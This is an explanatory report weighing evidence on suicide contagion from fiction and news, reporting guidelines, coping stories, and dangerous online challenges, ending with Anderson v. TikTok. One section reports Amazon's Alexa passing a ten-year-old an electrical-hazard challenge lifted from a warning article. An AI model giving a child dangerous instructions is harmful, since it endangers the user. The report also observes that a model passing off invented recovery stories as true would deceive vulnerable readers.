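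Both of the better studies of deaths, one from Ontario and one of American data by Niederkrotenthaler's own group, concerned *13 Reasons Why*. The review left out overlapping analyses of the same American deaths, including those by Bridge and Romer. Together, the two studies gave a rate ratio of 1.18, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.27. This is higher than the 1.13 first published for the United States, probably because the researchers reanalysed both sets of data with a separate allowance for March. That allowance keeps the high March figure from raising the number of deaths expected in April, but it doesn't explain why March was high.

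Adding the four weaker studies of deaths left the ratio at 1.18 but widened the interval to between 1.00 and 1.40. For attempts, the two better studies gave a ratio of 1.33, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.09, which is compatible with a 16% fall, no effect or a doubling. One covered a single children's hospital in Oklahoma after *13 Reasons Why*, and the other covered 49 British emergency departments after a 1996 episode of the hospital drama *Casualty*. With the four weaker studies included, the interval was 1.07 to 1.47, which excludes 1 (no effect), but this result depends on studies that the researchers considered seriously flawed.

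They also found signs of publication bias, which were clearer for deaths than for attempts. All six studies of attempts had a ratio above 1, as did four of the six studies of deaths. If some studies went unpublished, the true averages would be lower than the reported ones, but with so few studies, real differences between the dramas could also produce these signs of bias.

The dramas in the meta-analysis are unlikely to be typical of fiction about suicide, because researchers have little reason to collect death records after a drama that alarmed nobody. Unpublished results are probably a smaller problem for *13 Reasons Why* itself, because the series was so controversial that researchers could also publish a finding of no effect, as Romer did.

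An earlier meta-analysis, Ferguson's *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019), had reached the opposite conclusion after combining population studies with smaller surveys and experiments. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen report in *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors* that Ferguson concluded the evidence could not support the claim that fictional suicides lead to contagion, which is more cautious than saying that fiction has no effect.

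Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Ferguson mixed very different designs, treated deaths and symptoms of depression as one kind of outcome, omitted several key studies and did not rate the quality of the rest in a structured way. The mixing is a serious fault. About 3.5 in every million Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month before 13 Reasons Why was released, so an experiment on the mood of a few hundred people after a film cannot detect a change in that rate. Nor can Ferguson's survey of 174 young people and their caregivers, which found no link between watching dramas about suicide and suicidal thoughts. But two studies of one series are not enough to show that fiction in general causes suicides.

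### A German series broadcast twice

An older case provides a natural experiment, because it exposed people to something researchers could not ethically have arranged. In 1981 the German channel ZDF showed *Tod eines Schülers* ("Death of a Student"), a weekly drama in six episodes, and repeated it in 1982. The student dies in the first episode, and the other five are about why. In a 1988 study summarised by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, Schmidtke and Häfner compared suicides in about ten weeks around each broadcast with those in the same weeks of other years between 1976 and 1984. They found more suicides by the method in the series, particularly among young men.

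The German result looks more like imitation than the American one, since the rise was in the method shown and among people who resembled the character. The date of exposure is also clearer than for a streaming release, because viewers had to watch at a fixed time. The programme was broadcast twice, and a rise after both broadcasts is less likely to be a coincidence than a rise after one.

The 2021 meta-analysis rated Schmidtke and Häfner's study at serious risk of bias. The older studies received this rating partly because they did not adjust for long-term trends or other possible causes. Schmidtke and Häfner also counted only deaths by the method shown, so some or all of the rise could be due to people switching from other methods.

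### The deleted scene and guidance for screenwriters

Netflix strengthened its warnings in May 2017 and cut the suicide scene in July 2019, about two months after the American studies appeared. Researchers can learn little from the cut about whether the scene was harmful, because most of the audience had probably watched it two years earlier.

Criticism of the series also prompted two sets of guidance in 2019, one from the World Health Organization for filmmakers and others working on stage and screen, and the other a set of national recommendations for depicting suicide from the US National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention. Guidelines for entertainment media advise against showing the method and recommend telling viewers how to find help, according to CHC's *NIMH-Funded Study Finds “13 Reasons Why” Associated with Increase in Youth Suicide*. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also recommend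 showing characters who cope with suicidal thoughts. They cite the British youth drama *Hollyoaks*, whose writers changed a script in 2012 after working with Samaritans.

This advice is based more on research on news than on research on fiction. Bridge and colleagues could not tell whether the scene, the lack of helpline information or something else explained the rise they found, and they note that nobody had yet tested whether fictional stories of coping reduce suicidal behaviour. Even so, strong evidence isn't needed to justify leaving out the method, because a drama loses little without it. Banning the subject altogether would require much better evidence, since it would also remove stories that might help people.

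### What follows for other fiction

The other three weak studies of deaths in the 2021 meta-analysis found no clear rise. They covered very different stories. Only two of 15 storylines in a study of American soap operas from 1977 involved a fatal act, and a BBC series from 1972 was about the work of Samaritans. An average over such stories is a poor guide to any one of them. The research gives some reason to worry about explicit, widely watched dramas centred on one young person's suicide, but no reason to think that every story that mentions suicide raises the suicide rate.

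Death records can reveal the effects of only very popular works. If a third of Americans aged 10 to 17 watched *13 Reasons Why* in April 2017, and the whole 29% rise in suicides came from those viewers, their risk that month would have nearly doubled. If a lesser-known drama doubled its viewers' risk but only 1% of the age group saw it, suicides would rise from about 116 a month to about 117, which no time series would detect. A finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that a work with a small audience is safe, and this method cannot assess a story that only one person reads, such as one that a chatbot writes on request.

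## Suicide reporting guidelines, from the Vienna subway to Canada

Suicide reporting guidelines are based on the idea that if some reports lead to further deaths, journalists can prevent some of those deaths by changing what they write. The best-known test of this idea took place in Vienna in 1987.

### The Vienna subway

The first sections of Vienna's subway opened in 1978. Suicides there rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them in dramatic terms. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for the press and began talks with journalists. The talks ended in an agreement not to report suicides, according to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994).

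According to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, 19 people died by suicide or attempted it on the Vienna subway in the first half of 1987, and three did in the second half. Sonneck and colleagues put the fall in suicides at 75% and found that it lasted for five years. In *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, Etzersdorfer and Sonneck followed the numbers until 1996, when they were still low.

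If each of the 22 events had been equally likely to happen in either half of the year, three or fewer would have fallen in the second half about four times in 10,000. That calculation overstates the evidence that the agreement worked, because the association acted after an unusual rise, and numbers tend to fall after a peak anyway. They stayed low for too long to be explained by a brief lull, but they would also have stayed low if a temporary wave had ended by itself. No comparison city shows what would have happened without the agreement. Sonneck and colleagues also found no significant link between clusters of subway suicides and media reports, although imitation should have produced one.

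Some people might have died by another method instead. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for media professionals, reports that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%, which is evidence that few people switched. However, coverage of subway suicides alone seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. In *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, Sonneck had concluded from an earlier survey of newspaper articles that any media influence was substantial only for particular methods.

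Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck later used time-series models to estimate that Austria as a whole had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with a confidence interval from 13 to 149. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by 16 in half a year, which could account for less than half of that. Austria's suicide rate had been rising slightly and began a long decline in 1987, but anything else that began to help at about that time, such as better treatment of depression, would look the same in the national figures. The regional results are more persuasive, because the decline was mainly in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

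The systematic review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* rightly treats the many Vienna papers as one study with follow-ups. The newspapers changed the amount and style of their coverage at the same time, so we cannot tell from the Vienna figures whether less coverage or better wording made the difference.

### Comparing newspaper articles

In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues studied which kinds of article were followed by more or fewer suicides. They collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005 and checked each one for features listed in 15 sets of guidelines. In the region where more than a tenth of people read the newspaper, they compared suicides in the week starting on the day of publication with those in the week starting 14 days earlier.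 They skipped the week in between in case television had already reported the news.

Suicides tended to rise after repeated coverage of the same death, and after articles that repeated myths about suicide or referred to an epidemic. They tended to fall after articles about someone who had thought about suicide but had not acted. The researchers also sorted the articles statistically into four classes. Suicides fell after articles in the "mastery of crisis" class, which were about people who had coped with adversity in other ways. The researchers named this fall the Papageno effect. Suicides rose after articles dominated by expert opinion or by statistics, a finding that fits the guidelines less well.

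The associations were weak. The correlation for repeated coverage was 0.12, so such coverage explained between 1% and 2% of the variation in suicides. Articles from the same region and week were also matched with the same deaths, so 497 articles provide much less information than 497 separate events would. And a newspaper may write about an epidemic, or ask an expert for comment, because suicides are already rising.

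### The World Health Organization's recommendations

The World Health Organization writes its guide with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The fourth edition, from 2023, lists six things to do and eight to avoid. In the table, "Austrian articles" refers to the 2010 study, and "Youth clusters" refers to American research by Gould and colleagues. The guide summarises that research, which found that the first death in a cluster was often linked to more prominent, explicit and detailed newspaper stories.

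| Recommendation | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | A distressed reader can act on it | No link with fewer suicides in the Austrian articles |
| Give accurate facts about suicide | Myths may encourage imitation | Mixed: in Austria, suicides rose after articles with myths, but also after those dominated by statistics |
| Tell stories of coping | Readers may copy the coping | Randomised trials, which measured suicidal thoughts |
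| Take particular care with celebrities | Many readers admire them | A 13% average rise after such reports, but few tests of whether careful reports avoid it |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | They may be in crisis, and grief affects memory | Concerns welfare and accuracy more than imitation |
| Recognise that the work may affect journalists | They may need support themselves | Concerns staff welfare |
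| Do not make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | Prominence and repetition increase the risk | Austrian articles (repetition) and youth clusters (front pages) |
| Do not describe the method | A vulnerable reader may imitate it | A 30% average rise in suicides by a celebrity's method |
| Do not name the location | A place can become known for suicides | Small correlations at one site, and Vienna |
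| Do not sensationalise or normalise suicide | It may seem a common or reasonable response | Austrian articles that referred to an epidemic |
| Do not reduce a suicide to one cause | Readers with the same problem may identify with the person | Little direct evidence |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Headlines attract attention | Youth clusters |
| Do not use photographs, footage or social media links | Images can come back to mind in a later crisis | Youth clusters |
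| Do not report details of a suicide note | It can romanticise the death | Youth clusters |

*How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour* studied a single site over seven years. Suspected suicides there increased slightly after news coverage, generally within a day or two, particularly if the reports mentioned the method and the location. Every correlation was below 0.3.

The guide is more flexible than the table suggests. If an editor decides that a report must mention the method, the report should do so once, in general terms and in the middle of the story. Contact details for help should preferably come at the beginning and list only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm readers. Reports should say that someone "died by suicide", since "committed" implies a crime. The guide also warns against flooding a community with stories about suicide, even helpful ones.

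These rules are difficult to test separately because a sensational report usually breaks several at once. A link between photographs and later deaths, for example, may actually be due to front-page placement or the headline. Success is also hard to detect because, as Scotti Requena and colleagues point out, guidelines are mostly meant to prevent a rise in suicides, and a prevented rise does not appear in the records.

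Most people who discuss suicide online are not journalists deciding whether to run a story. A teenager whose friend has just posted about suicide, for example, needs to know how to reply. The #chatsafe guidelines, from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, aim to help young people discuss suicide safely online. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* describes how young people helped to design a campaign for the project. They asked for advice on helping others, information on where to find help, characters they could identify with, and stories of young people who had overcome suicidal thoughts. Their requests show what they would find useful, but not whether the campaign prevents suicidal behaviour.

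### Compliance, press freedom and silence

Most guidelines are voluntary, and journalists often ignore them. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 14 studies of how reporting changed after guidelines came out. For each rule, they divided the share of articles that followed it afterwards by the share that followed it before. The clearest improvement was in educating the public about suicide, with a ratio of 1.56 (confidence interval 1.30 to 1.88). The ratio was 1.33 for leaving out the method and 1.16 for not oversimplifying the cause. There was no improvement in the use of photographs, the placing of stories or the reporting of suicide notes. The ratio for including information about where to find help was 3.48, but its confidence interval, 0.92 to 13.10, includes 1, which would mean no change.

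Only three studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the guidelines could have reduced suicides substantially, increased them or had no effect. Scotti Requena and colleagues think guidelines work best when journalists help to write them and researchers keep promoting them. This is plausible, but the original studies rarely described such efforts well enough to test it.

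A government could try to enforce compliance by law. Guyana restricts the reporting of suicides, and Shaw, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of media interventions*, know of no other country that does. There is some evidence that not reporting suicides can reduce them. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, reviewed 56 articles and found six that reported fewer suicides or attempts after coverage was reduced or changed. One, an American study from 1970, found that women's suicide rate fell during a newspaper blackout. The other five appear to be from Austria.

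But a legal ban on reporting suicides has serious drawbacks. It would have kept the public from learning about the deaths at France Télécom, where investigators later found institutional harassment. A ban may also add to the stigma that keeps people from asking for help, and it would suppress stories of recovery as well as death. Voluntary rules about how to report a suicide avoid most of these problems, so they are easier to justify than a ban when the evidence is weak.

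### Reporting and suicides in Toronto

Canadian journalists were wary of the experts' advice. In April 2014 they published their own guidelines, *Mindset*, which told reporters not to "shy away from writing about suicide" and to cover it as they would murder. Like the international guidelines, *Mindset* advised leaving out details of the method, among other things, but it denied that news reports lead to imitation. From November 2015, psychiatrists and other researchers responded with forums for editors, conference sessions, new guidelines and many informal conversations. The two sides gradually moved toward agreement. A *Mindset* author helped to write the psychiatrists' 2018 guidelines, and the latest edition of *Mindset* accepts that contagion is a concern.

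Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, studied the campaign's results in the Toronto area. Several of them had taken part in the campaign. They drew a random sample of 75 articles a year for 12 years from major newspapers and news websites, and recorded whether each article contained features that guidelines discourage or recommend. They did not combine these into a single score. They mainly compared the six years before the campaign with the three years after its main activities ended in November 2018.

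| Feature | Articles before | Articles after |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the method | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Describes the method in detail | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Shows a photograph of the person who died | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| Gives a simplistic reason | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| Lists sources of help | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Describes warning signs | 0.9% | 34.9% |
| Contains a message of hope | 4.2% | 11.0% |

Sinyor and colleagues overstate the change when they call it an across-the-board improvement, because simplistic explanations became more common. Far fewer articles mentioned a method, but 37 of the 39 that did described it in detail, compared with 54 of 237 before. The share of articles about a particular person's death or suicidality also fell, from 78% to 34%, and such articles have more occasion to mention a method or print a photograph. This shift does not explain the whole improvement, because there were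 about 73 articles mentioning a method for every 100 about a suicide death before the campaign, and about 31 afterwards.

Average monthly suicides fell from 70.1 to 62.2, a rate ratio of 0.89. When the researchers used a time-series model to adjust for unemployment, prices and population, the estimated fall was 5.4 a month and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The data are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer suicides a month to one more. Unexpectedly, the model also linked higher unemployment to fewer suicides, possibly because the COVID-19 pandemic took up much of the later period and changed far more than employment.

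A study of this size would probably miss a realistic effect anyway. If better reporting completely prevented a 13% rise in suicides in the month after each of two celebrity deaths a year, the annual total would be about 2% lower. In Toronto that would be about 55 fewer deaths out of 2,500 over three years, while chance alone can easily move the total by 100 in either direction. The Canadian results are therefore good evidence that journalists changed their reporting after the campaign, but they provide almost none about whether the change saved lives. An earlier study, *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*, also found that reporting improved after the Canadian Psychiatric Association issued guidelines in 2009.

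Sinyor and colleagues suspect that the guidelines concentrate too much on details. They classified all 3,065 major articles about suicide from 2020 and 2021 by their main message. More than half told the story of a death or an attempt, and only 3.6% told a story of survival. In Austria in 2005, the share of coping stories had been 9%. (That is only about 45 of the articles in the 2010 study, a small basis for the original Papageno finding.)

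### Stories of death and survival

An earlier Toronto study, *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022), tried to measure the effect of the overall story, using 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014. It classed articles as "Werther" narratives if they described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide and its method. "Papageno" narratives contained at least one helpful element, such as a message of hope or advice on approaching a suicidal person, and did not mention any death or attempt. There were 2,882 Werther narratives and 355 Papageno narratives.

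In the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off following Werther narratives, declined following Papageno narratives, and changed little following the rest. The differences were largest in the fourth week. Hawley and colleagues had not expected this and accept that it may be due to chance.

A larger problem with the method is that the researchers treated every article as a separate event, even though newspapers published about 14 Werther narratives a week. Almost every suicide in Toronto in those four years therefore came soon after dozens of these narratives, and many of the same deaths also followed a Papageno narrative. The study has about 200 weeks of data, but its statistical tests treat the data as thousands of independent observations.

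The definitions also make it hard to tell which features matter. An article that listed warning signs could count as a Papageno narrative even if it told no one's story. A Werther narrative could include a celebrity, a method or both. The results are consistent with advice to leave out methods and write more about survival, but they do not show that the narrative matters more than the details.

### Do stories of coping help?

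Experiments avoid many of these problems, because researchers can assign a hopeful story at random and measure suicidal thoughts afterwards. For example, in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video about a boy who got help for suicidal thoughts or one unrelated to mental health. The participants answered questions before the video, immediately after it and four weeks later.

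Another trial, *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, took place in two Vienna hospitals. Some patients read an interview with a person who had come close to a suicide attempt but called a crisis line and recovered. Others read an article of similar length and style on an unrelated subject. To help patients identify with the person in the article, the researchers matched that person's sex to the patient's. A more recent experiment, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), tested social media posts about hope and recovery.

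The World Health Organization counts eight randomised trials since the 2010 study that found protective effects. It also cites a meta-analysis in which stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* reports that the same meta-analysis found clearer benefits from personal stories than from other prevention messages.

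This is the best evidence for any of the recommendations, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. But it concerns suicidal thoughts, and most people who have them do not attempt suicide. The hospital trial also excluded patients at imminent risk of self-harm, for ethical reasons, so its results may not apply to the people in most danger. And a trial that compares a story of recovery with an article on an unrelated subject cannot show whether any sympathetic article about mental health would have helped as much.

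The most striking evidence about deaths comes from a song by the American hip-hop artist Logic about surviving a suicidal crisis, which has the telephone number of the national crisis line as its title. According to the World Health Organization's summary, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected during the 34 days when the song attracted most attention on social media, a rise of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%. Allowing for chance variation in the number of deaths, but not for error in the forecast of expected deaths, the range is roughly 120 to 370 fewer.

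The additional calls probably do not explain the whole fall. If they did, about one in every 37 additional callers would otherwise have died within those few weeks, which seems far too many. The song may also have helped people who never called, for instance by prompting them to talk to a friend, or the forecast may have been somewhat too high. The song was unusually popular, so an ordinary newspaper interview about recovery is unlikely to have a measurable effect on national figures.

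No trial appears to have tested recovery stories written by AI models. Researchers have started with the simpler question of whether these models follow the guidelines when they write about suicide. *Evaluating the Quality of Suicide-Related Narratives Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a conference abstract, describes a plan to collect 825 texts from three chatbots in five styles, including tabloid news and teenage fiction. The researchers had coded only 100 pilot responses by then, all from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Even a text that follows every guideline might help readers less than a real person's account, because the benefit may depend on knowing that someone actually survived. Presenting an invented story as true would deceive vulnerable people.

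## Dangerous online challenges and the Alexa penny suggestion

An online challenge is usually a short video in which someone does something and dares viewers to film themselves doing it too. Viewers can often learn how to do it just by watching. Most challenges are dances or harmless jokes, but a few have injured or killed children.

### How a warning became a suggestion

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. The weather was bad, and she had been doing physical challenges set by a PE teacher on YouTube, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon’s Alexa Suggests Dangerous ‘Penny Challenge’ To 10-Year-Old Girl*. Alexa suggested one from the web that involved a serious electrical hazard. Her mother was with her, and the girl did not try it.

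Alexa reportedly took the reply from an online article that warned about such challenges, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) explains. Amazon has not published a technical account, but the warning probably became a suggestion in four steps:

1. The challenge spread online, and a website published an article to alert parents. To explain the danger, the writer described the act.
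2. The girl asked for a challenge. Alexa searched the web for matching text, and an article about a challenge matched well.
3. Alexa needed a reply short enough to speak, so it took one passage from the article. The description of the act fitted the request better than the warnings around it, because only the description contained something to do.
4. Alexa read the passage aloud. Someone looking at the web page would have seen the headline and the warnings, but the girl heard only the instructions.

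The article gave instructions for the challenge but discouraged readers from trying it. Alexa left out the discouragement, and because the girl had asked for something to do, the instructions served as encouragement. A filter for false or malicious sources would not have caught the problem, since every word could have been accurate and the website respectable.

Amazon said it had "quickly fixed" the error and would keep improving its systems, according to The Hill's *Amazon updates AI after Alexa tells 10-year-old to try ‘penny challenge’*. The company did not say what it had changed. It may have blocked that one answer, excluded articles about dangerous challenges, or stopped using the open web for such requests. Blocking only that answer would not have stopped Alexa from suggesting other challenges described in warnings.

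Suicide reporting guidelines advise journalists not to describe the method, and following the same rule in the article would also have prevented the incident. Parents would still have understood the danger from a warning that mentioned only an electrical hazard, and Alexa would have had no instructions to read out.

Newer assistants built on language models usually compose a reply instead of reading out a passage. They can take a whole article into account, including its warnings, but they can also describe a dangerous challenge without finding an article. OpenAI's rules for teenage users and the UK's Online Safety Act now mention dangerous challenges.

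### What teenagers report

A month before the Alexa incident, TikTok released a report on online challenges by Praesidio Safeguarding, an independent agency it had commissioned. Praesidio surveyed more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. About 5,400 of them were teenagers, according to Statista's *Impact of taking part in online challenges according to teens worldwide 2021*.

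Hypertext, a South African technology site, reports that 21% of the teenagers had taken part in any challenge, 2% in one they considered risky, and 0.3% in one they considered "really dangerous". Tubefilter's *TikTok Safety Study Finds Just 0.3% Of Teens Say They Participate* (2021) reports that the teenagers rated 48% of the challenges they had recently seen as safe, 32% as having some risk but safe overall, 14% as risky and dangerous, and 3% as very dangerous.

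TikTok had an interest in a low figure, which is a reason to look closely at the 0.3% but not to dismiss it. EMARKETER's *TikTok releases report on teen safety* describes the release as part of social media companies' efforts to show that they were protecting children as pressure from regulators grew.

The figure represents about 16 of the 5,400 teenagers. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.5%, and the whole figure could come from three respondents in every thousand ticking the box by mistake or as a joke. Other errors could make the figure too low. The teenagers judged the danger themselves, so the survey would miss anyone who did something dangerous but thought it was safe. It also left out children under 13, such as the girl who asked Alexa for a challenge. Even 0.3% of the roughly 30 million teenagers in the United States would be about 90,000 people.

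In 2015, Busse and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of choking games, in which young people restrict their own breathing. The median share who had ever taken part was 7.4%, much higher than the figure for "really dangerous" challenges. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of those young people learned the game from friends and never saw a video of it, but the difference suggests that asking about a particular act reveals more than asking about "really dangerous" challenges in general.

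How teenagers judge danger may be a bigger concern than how many take part in challenges. According to Tubefilter, teenagers told Praesidio that they judged it by watching other people's videos, reading the comments and talking to friends. Videos are a biased sample, because people who are badly hurt are less likely to post the result. In Bandura's experiments, children were less likely to copy an aggressive model they had seen punished, but viewers of challenge videos mostly see people who are unhurt and get attention and praise. Of the teenagers, 46% wanted better information about risks.

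### Poison-centre calls and deaths

Poison centre records are better evidence of copying than surveys because they include the product, the date, the person's age and whether the exposure was intentional. In January 2018, a dare to swallow a household cleaning product spread among American teenagers. The American Association of Poison Control Centers reported 39 intentional exposures to the product among people aged 13 to 19 in 2016, 53 in 2017, and 39 in the first 15 days of 2018. That was about 18 times the 2017 rate, which would have produced about two exposures in 15 days.

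This ratio is far larger than any found for suicides after news coverage, and chance cannot explain it. Publicity may have made people more likely to call a poison centre, but hardly 18 times more likely. It is unclear from the figures what the teenagers were copying, because newspapers and television were covering the dare as heavily as social media were. The behaviour was also rare, with 39 cases among 30 million teenagers, or about one in 770,000.

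Deaths are much harder to count. Death certificates do not distinguish choking-game deaths from other accidental deaths of the same kind, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) searched news reports for cases among people aged 6 to 19 between 1995 and 2007. It found 82 probable deaths. There were no more than three in any year up to 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and nine in the part of 2007 that the search covered.

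Better recording could explain the rise in reported deaths, rather than YouTube's opening to the public in 2005, because newspapers that have heard of choking games are more likely to attribute a death to one. The count also misses deaths that no newspaper covered or that a coroner recorded as suicides, and it may include some suicides mistaken for accidents. The game is older than online video, so many of the 82 children must have learned it from someone they knew.

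Knowing that a child had watched a video of a dangerous game does not show that the video caused the child's death. In a hypothetical country, ten children a year die playing the game before any video of it exists. A video then reaches 40% of children. Even if it influences nobody, about four of the ten children who die the next year will have seen it, and their families will have good reason to suspect it. If the video instead causes four extra deaths, the total rises to 14, which is well within the normal variation around ten.

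Investigators can sometimes find stronger evidence in an individual death. Challenge participants are supposed to film themselves, so a phone left recording is unusually direct evidence that a child was attempting a challenge. A viewing history can show whether and when the child watched a video of the challenge, and whether the child searched for it or the app recommended it. This evidence may establish that the child was copying a challenge, but not what would have happened if the child hadn't seen the video.

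### Momo and Blue Whale

People can underestimate a real danger, but they can also spread warnings about one that barely exists. In February 2019, schools, police forces and newspapers in the United Kingdom warned parents about the "Momo challenge", in which a frightening character supposedly appeared in messages and children's videos and told children to hurt themselves. British charities, including Samaritans and the NSPCC, a children's charity, said they knew of no confirmed case of harm. The NSPCC had received more calls about the challenge from journalists than from parents. The character's face came from a photograph of an unrelated Japanese sculpture.

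The Blue Whale scare began in Russia in 2016, when a newspaper linked about 130 teenage suicides to online groups that reportedly set young people a series of tasks ending in suicide. Other journalists investigated and could not confirm that the supposed game had caused any of the deaths. Hypertext calls the game a hoax and says it never came across a real instance. That goes slightly too far, because a Russian court convicted a man in 2017 of inciting young people to suicide through such groups. Some people did encourage suicide online, but there was no good evidence that an organised game was killing children around the world.

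TikTok's report treats hoaxes as a kind of dangerous challenge, according to Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges*. This makes sense because a hoax can do harm even if nobody is running the supposed game. Among teenagers who had come across a hoax, 31% told Praesidio that it had affected them badly, most often in their mental health. A warning about a hoax can also give a malicious person the idea of imitating the invented character.

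A TikTok executive quoted in Tubefilter observed that these hoaxes spread mainly through warnings. People forward them because they want to protect children and because sharing a warning seems harmless even if it turns out to be false. TikTok said it would remove alarmist warnings that treated self-harm hoaxes as real, while allowing posts that corrected them.

The Alexa incident and the Momo scare both began with attempts to protect children. The warning behind the Alexa incident described a real danger in too much detail. The Momo warning was mostly false, so leaving out details would not have corrected it. Anyone issuing a warning therefore needs to check that the danger exists and then describe it without advertising the challenge. A parent can tell a child that electricity can kill, or that nobody on the internet can force them to hurt themselves, without naming a challenge the child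 may never have heard of.

### How film classifiers judge imitable behaviour

Film classifiers have long had to decide which dangerous acts children may see. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which sets age ratings for films in the United Kingdom, calls such acts imitable or dangerous behaviour and weighs them alongside violence, drugs, sex and bad language, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If staff are in doubt, or a film falls between two categories, more senior colleagues may watch it, up to the chief executive and the president. The board occasionally asks specialists about a film's potential for harm.

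The 2019 edition of its guidelines set a different test for each age group, and the table paraphrases these tests. The 2024 revision mainly concerned other matters, such as violence, sex and language.

| Category | Test for dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|
| U (suitable for all) | The film must clearly disapprove of dangerous acts that young children may copy |
| PG (parental guidance) | No detail of acts young children are likely to copy, if the film presents them as safe or fun |
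| 12A and 12 | No promotion of dangerous acts that children are likely to copy |
| 15 | No dwelling on details that viewers could copy, for example of self-harm |
| 18 | Adults may generally choose for themselves, but the board can still cut harmful material |

The board therefore considers how dangerous the act is, whether children could copy it, how much detail they would learn, and whether the film makes it look safe, amusing or admirable. The likely audience also matters, because a six-year-old may not understand that something is a joke, while a 16-year-old may understand but be more capable of carrying out the act.

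The setting also affects how easily children can copy a dangerous act. A child hiding somewhere dangerous in an ordinary kitchen is easier to imitate than a wizard who jumps off a tower and flies away. *Paddington* (2014), a family comedy about a talking bear, received a PG partly for dangerous behaviour, including a scene in which the bear rides a skateboard while holding on to a bus. Many children have a skateboard and live near a bus route, so they could try this themselves.

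These tests are judgements, and nobody has shown that they prevent a measurable number of injuries, but they are useful for understanding the Alexa incident. The article presumably expressed disapproval of the challenge, as the U test requires. Alexa gave a ten-year-old who had asked for a game the same details without the disapproval, so its reply would have failed the tests for U, PG and 12.

The BBFC can judge a scene in context because it sees the finished film before the public does. A voice assistant creates the context of an answer as it responds, often without information about the listener's age. Social media feeds present a similar difficulty, and nobody classifies the AI-generated stunt videos now appearing in them.

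### Anderson v. TikTok

American courts have also considered who is responsible when an app recommends a dangerous challenge. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died. She alleges that the app's algorithm put a video of a choking challenge on her daughter's "For You" page, a personalised stream of recommended videos, and that her daughter died trying to copy it. She also alleges that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading and reaching children.

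A trial court dismissed the case in 2022 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996 that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, revived it. Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, wrote the majority opinion, which has three main steps:

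1. Section 230 protects a service only when someone sues it over information provided by another party. It does not protect the service's own speech.
2. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the month before, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video was therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 does not bar a claim based on it.

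The court considered only whether the law prevented the mother from suing, not whether TikTok was responsible for the death. At this stage it had to accept her allegations as true. It also limited the ruling to recommendations that users had not requested. If the girl had found the video by searching, Shwartz wrote, TikTok might be more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them.

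A third judge, Paul Matey, agreed that the case should continue, but for a different reason. He read Section 230 as protecting TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful.

The majority's second and third steps have attracted the most criticism. Delehanty (2024), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a platform's choice of what to display can be both its own protected expression and part of publishing someone else's content. A newspaper makes an editorial choice when it prints a reader's letter, and the common law could hold it liable for what the letter said. Congress passed Section 230 to protect online services from that kind of liability. If choosing what to display removes the protection, little of it may be left.

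This is a strong objection to the majority's reasoning, but it does not settle whether TikTok should be immune. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* supports the outcome but criticises the court's reasoning. Matey's approach avoids the First Amendment problem, though it would require Anderson to prove what TikTok knew. Delehanty also predicts that platforms facing such lawsuits would stop recommending useful content or remove anything legally risky.

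In October 2024, the full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. The court's earlier ruling conflicts with a 2019 Second Circuit decision that Section 230 covers how a platform arranges content as well as the content itself, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Reconsider Decision Narrowing TikTok's Section 230 Protections*.

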